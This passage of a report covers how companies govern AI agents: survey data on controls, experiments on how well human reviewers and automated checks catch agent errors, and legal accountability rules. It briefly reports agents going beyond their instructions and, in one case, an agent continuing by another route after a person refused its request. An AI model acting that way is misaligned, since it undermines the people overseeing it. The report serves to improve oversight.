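However, the controls may not be the cause. Telecoms companies and banks made up 13% of the sample but 30% of the organisations with full controls, while none of the 93 healthcare organisations had full controls. EY points out that telecoms companies and banks run operations centres around the clock and face rules on recovering from outages. They might have stopped more wrong actions because they already had experienced staff on duty at night. EY describes its comparisons as correlations and acknowledges that organisations already doing well with AI may invest more in controls.

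EconoTimes reports that 64% of organisations with full controls named saving time or money on individual tasks as a leading benefit of agents, compared with 39% of other organisations. The IBM Institute for Business Value claims that organisations with controls built into their systems deploy 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance. IBM warns that such associations don't prove causation. A large company with many engineers is likely to have both more agents and better controls. IBM also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells software for building them.

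Organisations with full controls were also more willing to delegate. Of these, 54% would let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the shares were 46% and 24%. It makes sense for a company to delegate more when it can catch mistakes, but the extra delegation can mean that more mistakes get through overall. For example, if better controls cut the share of wrong payments that get through by 40%, and the company then doubles the number of payments its agents make, it will have 20% more wrong payments than before.

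Among organisations without full controls, 20% already let agents start transactions, and 33% say they would let them do so without prior approval. The 33% is the greater concern, because the gap will widen if those organisations do this before they improve their controls.

### From 51% to 6%, depending on the test

Estimates of how many companies govern their agents well range from about half to almost none, mainly because pollsters use different tests. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise*, published in January 2026, gives one of the lower estimates: 21% of 3,235 leaders said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. EY (2026) used a looser test in a September poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at American public companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. In that poll, 91% used agentic AI, and 49% of those users had not tailored their governance framework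 to agents.

| Survey | What an organisation needed to qualify | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EY, American poll | A governance framework tailored to agents (users of agents only) | About 51% |
| EMA, in Mascellino | Automated detection and containment within minutes | 32% |
| Deloitte | A governance model for agents that the respondent considers mature | 21% |
| IBM Institute for Business Value | Complete readiness for the agents expected in the next year | 11% |
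| EY, global survey | Monitoring, early detection and recovery for most or all agents | 6% |

The shares fall as the tests move from documents to working controls across all agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and audit trails. These resemble the first step of EY's global test, which requires broad monitoring with exportable logs, and the results are similar, at 21% for Deloitte and 26% for EY. EY's final figure is much lower because the full test also requires early detection and rollback. IBM's 11% measures whether companies feel ready for next year's agents, and a company could feel unready for those while controlling today's well.

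The American poll also shows why having a framework is weak evidence of control. Of the companies using agents, 85% said some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement, so at least 34% had both such systems and a framework they had not adapted to agents.

In 2023, only 22% of the executives Kaspersky surveyed had discussed rules for generative AI. Most large companies now seem to have written some, but enforcement falls short. Christopher Steffen, who wrote EMA's report, places the gap "between what's written down and what's enforced", as Mascellino quotes him. The British regulators' survey supports him, since far more financial firms had policies than ongoing monitoring.

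### Why people want faster approval from a process they distrust

In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of decision-makers said AI initiatives need faster authorisation for their company to stay competitive. Of that group, 91% said the company's approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needs to be more effective. About 79% of all respondents therefore wanted both. Pogorelec concludes that the people pushing for faster sign-off are the same people who don't trust the sign-off process.

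Respondents who wanted faster authorisation appear to have been more likely than the rest to want better control of AI. Across the whole sample, 87% said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 91% of those who wanted faster authorisation. If both figures come from the same question, about 8% of the whole sample wanted better control but did not ask for faster authorisation. That is roughly 60% of the 13% who did not ask for faster authorisation. Rounding could move the 60% by nearly ten points either way, but not enough to close the difference.

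The two complaints are compatible if the approval process is both slow and weak. Suppose a committee meets once a month and reviews every new agent from a form. An agent that summarises meetings waits as long as one that pays suppliers. Once the committee approves the payment agent, nobody looks at it again, even when its owners give it access to a second bank account. The team that built the agent would complain about the month's delay, and the security manager would complain about the lack of review after approval.

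Delay can also weaken control by encouraging teams to deploy AI agents without review. In a separate IBM survey that EconoTimes covered in November, 75% of respondents said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action.

Some of the pattern may come from the survey itself. People who agree with one statement tend to agree with the next, and few managers would say that their company's controls need no improvement. The survey also covered much more than agents. Between 54% and 59% of respondents, depending on the type of AI, said their systems could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. One of the types was robotic process automation, which companies buy so that nobody has to approve each step of a fixed routine, such as copying figures between programs.

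Still, the respondents' other answers suggest that the distrust is real. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility or control, or losing track of agents' permissions. Strong governance, access controls and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45% of respondents, compared with 26% for deploying AI as fast as possible. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told the researchers that "blocking access doesn't work" and admitted to uploading company information to a personal AI app despite understanding the security risk.

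## Does human review catch the errors?

Companies that let AI agents act usually say that a person stays involved. Developers rely on people too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. But in recent experiments, people reviewing an AI system's work caught between about one in seven and just over half of its errors. They did better when they had few cases to review and gathered their own evidence.

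### Why attention fades

Psychologists described the problem long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where a computer did the routine work and a person watched for trouble. It cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

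Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, then asking a person to check its decisions. The operator can't repeat the calculations in time and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A manager who approves an agent's supplier payments has much the same difficulty. The manager can redo the match for one invoice in a few minutes, but redoing it for all of them would mean doing the agent's job.

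Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), covers two related failures. Complacency means watching a system too little, which occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the system hasn't flagged and to follow its wrong advice. Both affect experts as well as beginners, so a finance manager who approves payments between meetings may miss a false one despite years of experience.

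Reviewers' attention also fades because they seldom find errors. A reviewer who has checked 99 correct payments has learned that checking is usually unnecessary, and may miss an error in the hundredth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. An approval screen creates the same problem if approving takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation.

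### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Requiring people to check an algorithm's work may do harm if they can't do the checking. Green (2022) examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight those policies expect. The policies legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them, give "a false sense of security", and help vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) adds his explanation that overseers have many cases to review and a tight schedule.

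A poor reviewer still catches some errors, so having one is better than having none if nothing else changes. But suppose a board would limit an unsupervised agent to payments of £1,000, and raises the limit to £20,000 because a manager will approve each one. If the manager approves nearly everything, the company is worse off than it would have been with no manager and the lower limit.

Green would still allow human review, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public's representatives approve it. A company could apply the same test by asking what share of errors its reviewers catch before it counts review as a safeguard. Because several laws require human oversight, this share also matters legally.

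### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide the best data on approval because they ask for it so often. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless.

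Anthropic directly tested how carefully users review permission requests in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more requests.

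Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action in place of the user, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic makes the product that won this comparison, and the conditions were unfavourable to the human testers. They worked in an artificial environment, where a destructive command would not have harmed them. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue, since testers who saw the command late may have worked differently from those who saw it early.

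Automated checks also miss errors. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, Anthropic's check missed 17%. In the cases it missed, the check usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, if a user asks an agent to "clean up" some work, the check has to infer whether that includes deleting the work's history, which the user already knows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

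Users often approve agents' actions carelessly because the requests are too frequent or too uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, in many cases to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for users to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script.

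A long record of approvals may be poor evidence of how well an agent has behaved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A manager who extends an agent's authority because staff have approved its last thousand actions may be relying on approvals that involved little review.

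### Errors that look like finished work

The command in Anthropic's test was obviously dangerous, but many errors are harder to see because the work looks complete. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

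In one task, reconciling a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants corrected the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The table shows how far participants got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
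|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

They corrected the other two errors without a targeted test. Nearly everyone made some effort, but much of it was generic, such as asking the same agent to check its own code. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed the error, so a manager can't identify weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

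An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only tentative evidence that they quickly became complacent again.

Better explanations can increase reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong. Participants saw the agent's ordinary record of its steps for some tasks and, for others, a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

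Participants' accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole improvement came from rejecting fewer correct ones. The new display helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But it also raised their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

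The display drew on the agent's own reasoning, so it put a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly concluded it had met. In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A payment agent could show a manager a list of green ticks for an invoice it had misread.

### Intending to check

People's plans for oversight look better than these results. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people, most of them computer science and engineering students, judged an AI system's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, they chose how they would use the system for a similar task in future. Across 392 trials, they chose to use it and verify the result in 58.7%, to reject its help in 29.1%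 and to delegate fully in 12.2%.

Those are intentions, since nobody had to carry out the verification, which might have meant glancing at the work or redoing all of it. Executives who tell pollsters that a person will stay involved are also describing plans. The researchers want future studies to record "delegation traces", meaning what users actually hand over, check and take back during a task, but have not yet collected any.

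Participants' intentions also shifted, and the odds that they would choose to give the system more control rose by about 22% with each successive task. If that rate held throughout, the odds would more than triple between the first task and the seventh. The estimate is uncertain, and the study can't separate the effects of fatigue from those of growing familiarity. Trust ratings showed no similar trend, so a company that surveys its reviewers' trust could miss the change.

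### Two hundred approvals a day

If a reviewer approves or refuses 200 agent actions a day, 1% of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, then four of the ten wrong actions in a five-day week get through. That 60% is high compared with the experimental results. About six would get through at the 39% catch rate that Dissanayake and colleagues found, and between eight and nine at the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

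Now suppose software selects the 20 riskiest actions each day for review and lets the other 180 proceed. If the selection includes a share *r* of the wrong actions, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of those, the number that get through each week is

10 × (1 − *rd*).

| What the reviewer sees each day | Wrong actions selected (*r*) | Of those, caught (*d*) | Wrong actions that get through each week |
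|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions | 100% | 60% | 4.0 |
| 20, well chosen, with more careful review | 90% | 80% | 2.8 |
| 20, well chosen, with no more care than before | 90% | 60% | 4.6 |
| 20, poorly chosen, with more careful review | 50% | 80% | 6.0 |
| 20 at random, with more careful review | 10% | 80% | 9.2 |

The shorter list prevents more errors only if *rd*, the share of wrong actions that are both selected and caught, is above 60%. If the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong actions on the list, the selection must include more than three-quarters of all wrong actions. There is some reason to expect the reviewer to check the shorter list more closely. Reviewing all 200 actions at one minute each takes three hours and twenty minutes, which would allow ten minutes for each of the 20 on the shorter list. With a good selection, about one action in 11 is wrong instead of one in 100, so the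 reviewer finds errors often enough to stay attentive.

AI systems differ considerably in how well they select work for human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The second was presumably better at identifying its own doubtful cases, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

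"Riskiest" can also mean either most likely to be wrong or most costly if wrong. If the week's ten errors are nine £50 expenses in the wrong category and one £18,400 payment to the wrong account, a selection that includes only the payment scores badly on *r*, but stopping that payment protects about 98% of the money involved. A company should usually rank payments by expected loss, which is the probability of an error multiplied by its cost.

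Fraudsters can exploit a predictable selection of actions for review. If they learn that a person reviews only payments above £5,000, they will send invoices for £4,900. Reviewing a few of the other 180 actions at random makes that riskier for them and shows the company what its selection misses.

In May, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that screening actions by risk was the only approach promising both high security and little fatigue, and that no production system used it. Anthropic's auto mode now does something similar, although it usually blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for another way to proceed instead of asking a person first.

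### When review works

Some of the evidence against human review comes from studies of people with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks similar to their own work. However, a few studies of experts on realistic tasks found weak signs of bias, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are also prone to automation bias.

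Human review works better when there are fewer cases to review. One plan can replace dozens of separate approvals, and Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach rather than an error the user found, but users are evidently reading the plans. The agent may still carry out a good plan badly.

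Independent information probably helps reviewers more than anything else. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants corrected 26 of the 35 errors for which they had produced evidence of the problem, and only 2 of the other 36. More skilled participants may have been better at both producing such evidence and correcting errors, so the evidence may not explain the whole difference. For a supplier payment, independent information would be the original delivery note or a call to the supplier on a number already on file, not the agent's summary.

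Reviewers also need time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not. Part of the difference is the time spent making the correction. Still, a manager with 200 approvals to do in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to open a delivery note.

The effect of a reviewer's authority to refuse has the least direct evidence, because none of these experiments varied it. A clerk whose boss complains about every late payment has formal authority to refuse but a strong incentive not to use it. A refusal also has to stop the agent from doing what was refused. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

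A company can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions by planting harmless errors, as Anthropic did, and counting how many they catch. The planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since participants did better right after an obvious failure. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting a few errors in the review queue and telling staff to expect them should reduce that problem.

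### Approving actions or watching them

Approval and monitoring both fail when the reviewer is inattentive, but monitoring also fails when the reviewer is absent or slow. If the reviewer is at lunch, a payment that needs approval stays in the queue, while one that staff only monitor goes out. If someone monitoring payments notices six out of ten wrong ones, but three of them only after the money has left, seven wrong payments still go out.

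Monitoring depends on noticing that something is wrong, and the worst failures may be the least visible. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate different ways in which agents depart from what users expect. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, not measured detection rates, but they support Bainbridge's view that people need automatic alarms to catch rare problems, although someone then has to check that the alarms work.

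Watching a stream of actions does make patterns easier to spot than approving each action separately. Ten payments of £900 to a new supplier may each look normal, but a chart of the week's payments makes the pattern obvious. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that, as well as watching an agent live, developers set limits before it starts, plan the work with it and review the results afterwards. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a shortcut that also failed for participants in *Looks Fine to Me*.

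Users' preferences suggest a sensible way to decide when an agent should ask first. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with an agent. They most wanted it to ask first when the task was sending an email to a professor (4.65 out of 5). They did not feel as strongly about checking an assignment before submission, although the stakes were higher, apparently because they could verify the result before submitting anything.

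Approval suits actions that are few, hard to reverse and visible outside the company, while monitoring suits actions that are many and that staff can undo. A finance department could have a manager approve every change to a supplier's bank details, after calling the supplier, and let the agent match invoices under automatic alerts. The manager might then make three decisions in a morning instead of 200.

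## Who is accountable when a delegated system goes wrong?

A company that deploys an AI system stays responsible to its customers, investors and regulators for what the system does, and it can usually recover from the vendor only what their contract allows. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable because its chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. Air Canada had denied liability for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal took as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

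The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the customer had nobody else to sue. Mills notes that, according to the Law Commission, AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two companies' electronic agents can also form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A company whose purchasing agent orders 400 laptops instead of 40 may therefore have to pay for all of them, unless the supplier should have spotted the mistake.

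### What a company can recover from its vendor

Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If an invoice agent costs £24,000 a year and sends £310,000 to a fraudster, a company with such a contract could recover at most £24,000, and only if the vendor had breached the contract. The vendor may argue that the company gave the agent too much access. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts strike out an unreasonable cap in a vendor's standard terms, but they are less likely to do so for a large company that could have negotiated a higher cap.

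People outside the contract can sometimes sue the vendor directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against the company whose software screened applications for employers. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so a business can't use it to recover a misdirected payment.

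Regulators don't accept a vendor's assurances as a substitute for a firm's own checks. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the regulator raised the risk of overreliance in October. The UK government's adoption plan proposes a voluntary scheme in which independent assessors would certify AI vendors, so banks wouldn't each have to repeat the same basic checks. Each bank would still be responsible for managing the risks of the system it installed.

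Executives disagree about who should be liable when an AI system causes significant harm. In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 14% chose the vendor, 20% wanted vendor and user to share liability proportionally, and 19% wanted regulation that is not yet adequately in place. A third expected that by 2027 they would need formal legal or contractual terms on vendors' liability for agent failures. Companies can already negotiate such terms, though a small customer has little leverage over a large AI developer.

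### The executives who sign the accounts

Under section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood and fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for internal controls and state that they have recently evaluated them. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must examine those controls too.

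None of this prevents an agent from paying bills or posting entries. Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A policy that lets an agent pay invoices under £1,000 is a general authorisation, and a manager's approval of the £18,400 laptop payment is a specific one. The company has a problem if the agent makes a payment that neither kind of authorisation covers, or if nobody can tell whether it has.

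Companies can fail the section 404 assessment before anything goes wrong. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) rules, a material weakness is a flaw in controls that creates a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going uncorrected. If management finds one, it can't call the controls effective. At a large company, one miscategorized laptop invoice would hardly affect the accounts, but an agent that miscategorized every equipment purchase for a year might distort them badly. If nobody would catch that error, the weakness exists even while the agent's entries are right.

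Criminal liability depends on what the executives knew. Under section 906, knowingly certifying a report that doesn't comply carries up to ten years in prison, and doing so wilfully carries up to twenty. A finance chief who believed that accountants were checking the agent's entries faces much less criminal risk than one who knew they had stopped. Executives can lose pay even if they weren't at fault. A 2022 SEC rule makes listed companies recover excess incentive pay from executives after correcting certain accounting errors, whether a person or an agent made them.

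These duties only partly cover security. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief after Russian hackers tampered with its products. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, holding that "internal accounting controls" do not include cybersecurity controls in general. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. The accounting rules would still apply to an agent's access to the payment system, but probably not to its power to disconnect laptops.

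### Named managers in British finance

The UK's Senior Managers Regime assigns each important area of a financial firm to a named person. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can act against a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

A case from before AI agents shows that an executive can be held personally responsible for technology delegated to a supplier. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their money. TSB had relied on an IT supplier owned by its parent company. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB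 managed the supplier properly, and had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Regulators fined the bank far more, £48.65 million, but they can also publish findings against a manager, which stay on the manager's record after a change of job.

Mills concluded in July 2026 that the regime works well while people use AI as a tool, work alongside it or take its advice. Oversight becomes harder when the system prepares actions for a person to approve. When the system acts within limits and a person only monitors it, the accountable manager is still clear but may struggle to show meaningful control. Mills warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was in fact responsible for a harmful outcome. No firm told his review that the accountability model should change. He also thinks personal liability is useful when firms race to adopt AI, because a firm may treat a fine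 as a cost of growth, but a manager can't pass personal responsibility on to shareholders.

Firms mainly want to know what "reasonable steps" means for an AI agent. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in December 2025 that the regulator would use existing rules to hold bosses responsible, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). A month later, Parliament's Treasury Committee quoted the FCA's David Geale saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects from senior managers, as Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) recounts. Aveni sells AI to financial firms, but it fairly complains that managers knew they were responsible before they knew what that required.

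On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision and testing programmes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes the examples as help with applying the existing framework. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought they did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). On 24 November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for regulatory obligations (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026), a point few people had disputed.

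### Security and IT under European law

The EU's NIS2 directive (2022/2555) covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Under Article 20, their management bodies must approve and oversee cybersecurity measures and take training, and can be held liable if the organisation breaches its security duties. Those duties, listed in Article 21, include access control and supplier security, so a board can't leave an AI agent's access rights entirely to the security team. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so managers' personal liability varies. For the most critical organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If other measures fail, authorities can also seek to temporarily bar the chief executive of such an organisation from managerial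 functions there.

NIS2's definition of an incident covers any event that compromises the availability or integrity of data or services, so an AI agent that deletes a production database could cause one without an attacker being involved. If the incident is significant, Article 23 gives the organisation 24 hours after becoming aware of it to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It is unclear when awareness begins if a security agent processes the evidence and wrongly closes the alert. An organisation that argued it became aware only when an analyst reopened the case would have to explain why it let the agent close such alerts alone.

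The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (Regulation 2022/2554, or DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 gives the management body ultimate responsibility for the firm's technology risk, and under Article 28 a firm that uses outside technology services remains fully responsible for its legal obligations. Article 30 requires contracts to oblige the vendor to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. Contracts for important functions must also include rights to inspect and audit. A bank that can't get these terms from an agent's vendor should not use the agent for an important function. Article 30 doesn't require the vendor to compensate the bank for an agent's mistakes, so the liability cap still limits what the bank can recover.

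### Directors' duty of oversight

Shareholders who lose money after an AI failure may also try to sue the directors. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the leading case is *In re Caremark* (1996). Under *Caremark* and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors breach their duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and the *Caremark* court called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

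The SolarWinds case shows how difficult it is to hold directors liable for poor oversight. Shareholders alleged that a board committee had received one briefing on cybersecurity and had not reported to the full board before hackers struck. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022 because weak oversight of a business risk did not amount to bad faith, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision. Claims have gone further where people died and the company was subject to safety laws. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak. Boeing's directors settled a claim over two 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

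A board that lets an AI agent handle payments after a short discussion is unlikely to lose in court, even if the decision turns out badly. The risk rises if directors ignore repeated warnings that the agent is breaking the law. Shareholders need documents to prove this, and a 2025 amendment to Delaware law limited what they can demand, mostly to formal board materials. Senior officers may also be more exposed since a 2023 case about McDonald's, in which Delaware's Court of Chancery held that they owe a similar duty of oversight within their own areas. This could expose a finance or security chief who ignores an agent's failures.

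### Who owns the outcome inside the company

Warnings about AI seem to reach senior leaders. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, reports a survey of 3,221 executives that the polling company Censuswide ran for IBM in September. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or C-suite in the past year, and 40% of those organisations, about a third of the whole sample, had changed their AI policy or framework in response.

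The other 60% did not necessarily ignore a warning. The C-suite includes the chief information officer, who would hear about many technical failures anyway, and some incidents are best handled by withdrawing one permission without changing the policy. But a director who has read an incident report can no longer claim not to have known about the problem.

Almost all the executives (98%) said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. They agreed far less about who was responsible when an agent caused harm. Only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. IBM interprets this as a lack of consensus on accountability, but it may partly reflect sensible differences between companies. One firm can make its finance chief responsible for a payment agent while another chooses its technology chief, and responsibility can be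 clear in both.

The confusion is more likely to arise within a single case. When an agent pays a forged invoice, the finance chief is responsible for payments, the technology chief for the system, the security chief for its access rights and the purchasing department for the vendor's contract. Each can truthfully point to someone else's decision. A board-level owner of "AI risk" doesn't resolve this, because that person probably didn't set the agent's payment limit. Only 37% of the executives said their organisation had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in AI governance, which means many boards have accepted responsibility for a risk they haven't measured.

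### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) calls a company that uses an AI system in its work a "deployer". Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

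None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. In IBM's survey, 41% of executives in the EU said they were accelerating governance spending ahead of the 2027 date.

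Much of the work in this field will remain outside the high-risk rules even then. Annex III concentrates on decisions that affect people's safety, rights or livelihoods, such as hiring, border control and access to public benefits. It doesn't list matching invoices, closing the accounts or restarting servers. It includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not AI used to detect financial fraud. It also covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

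A system's purpose matters more than the department that runs it. A security tool that looks for malware is probably not on the high-risk list, but one that scores employees' behaviour to find potential insiders may count as monitoring workers, which is on the list. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can take on the heavier duties of a provider. A finance team that lets its invoice agent start rating sole traders for credit might take on those duties without realising.

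### Does existing law suffice?

Those who think existing law is enough point out that companies have always acted through others. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* argues that the British regime never required senior managers to do everything themselves and already allows for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology. The FCA has no plans for AI-specific rules, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), although the Treasury Committee has criticised regulators' approach. An older case supports the view that existing law is enough. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls without needing to decide what the software "intended".

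The opposing argument is that AI agents spread a decision across so many people and systems that no court or regulator can establish that anyone was at fault. This argument applies more strongly to individuals than to companies, because the rules for each require different things to be proved.

| Rule | Who answers | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a customer or supplier | The company | The company broke the contract |
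| SEC's 2022 rule on recovering pay | Executives of listed companies | An accounting correction shows that they received too much; no fault needed |
| DORA, Article 28 | The financial firm | The firm failed an obligation, even if its vendor caused the failure |
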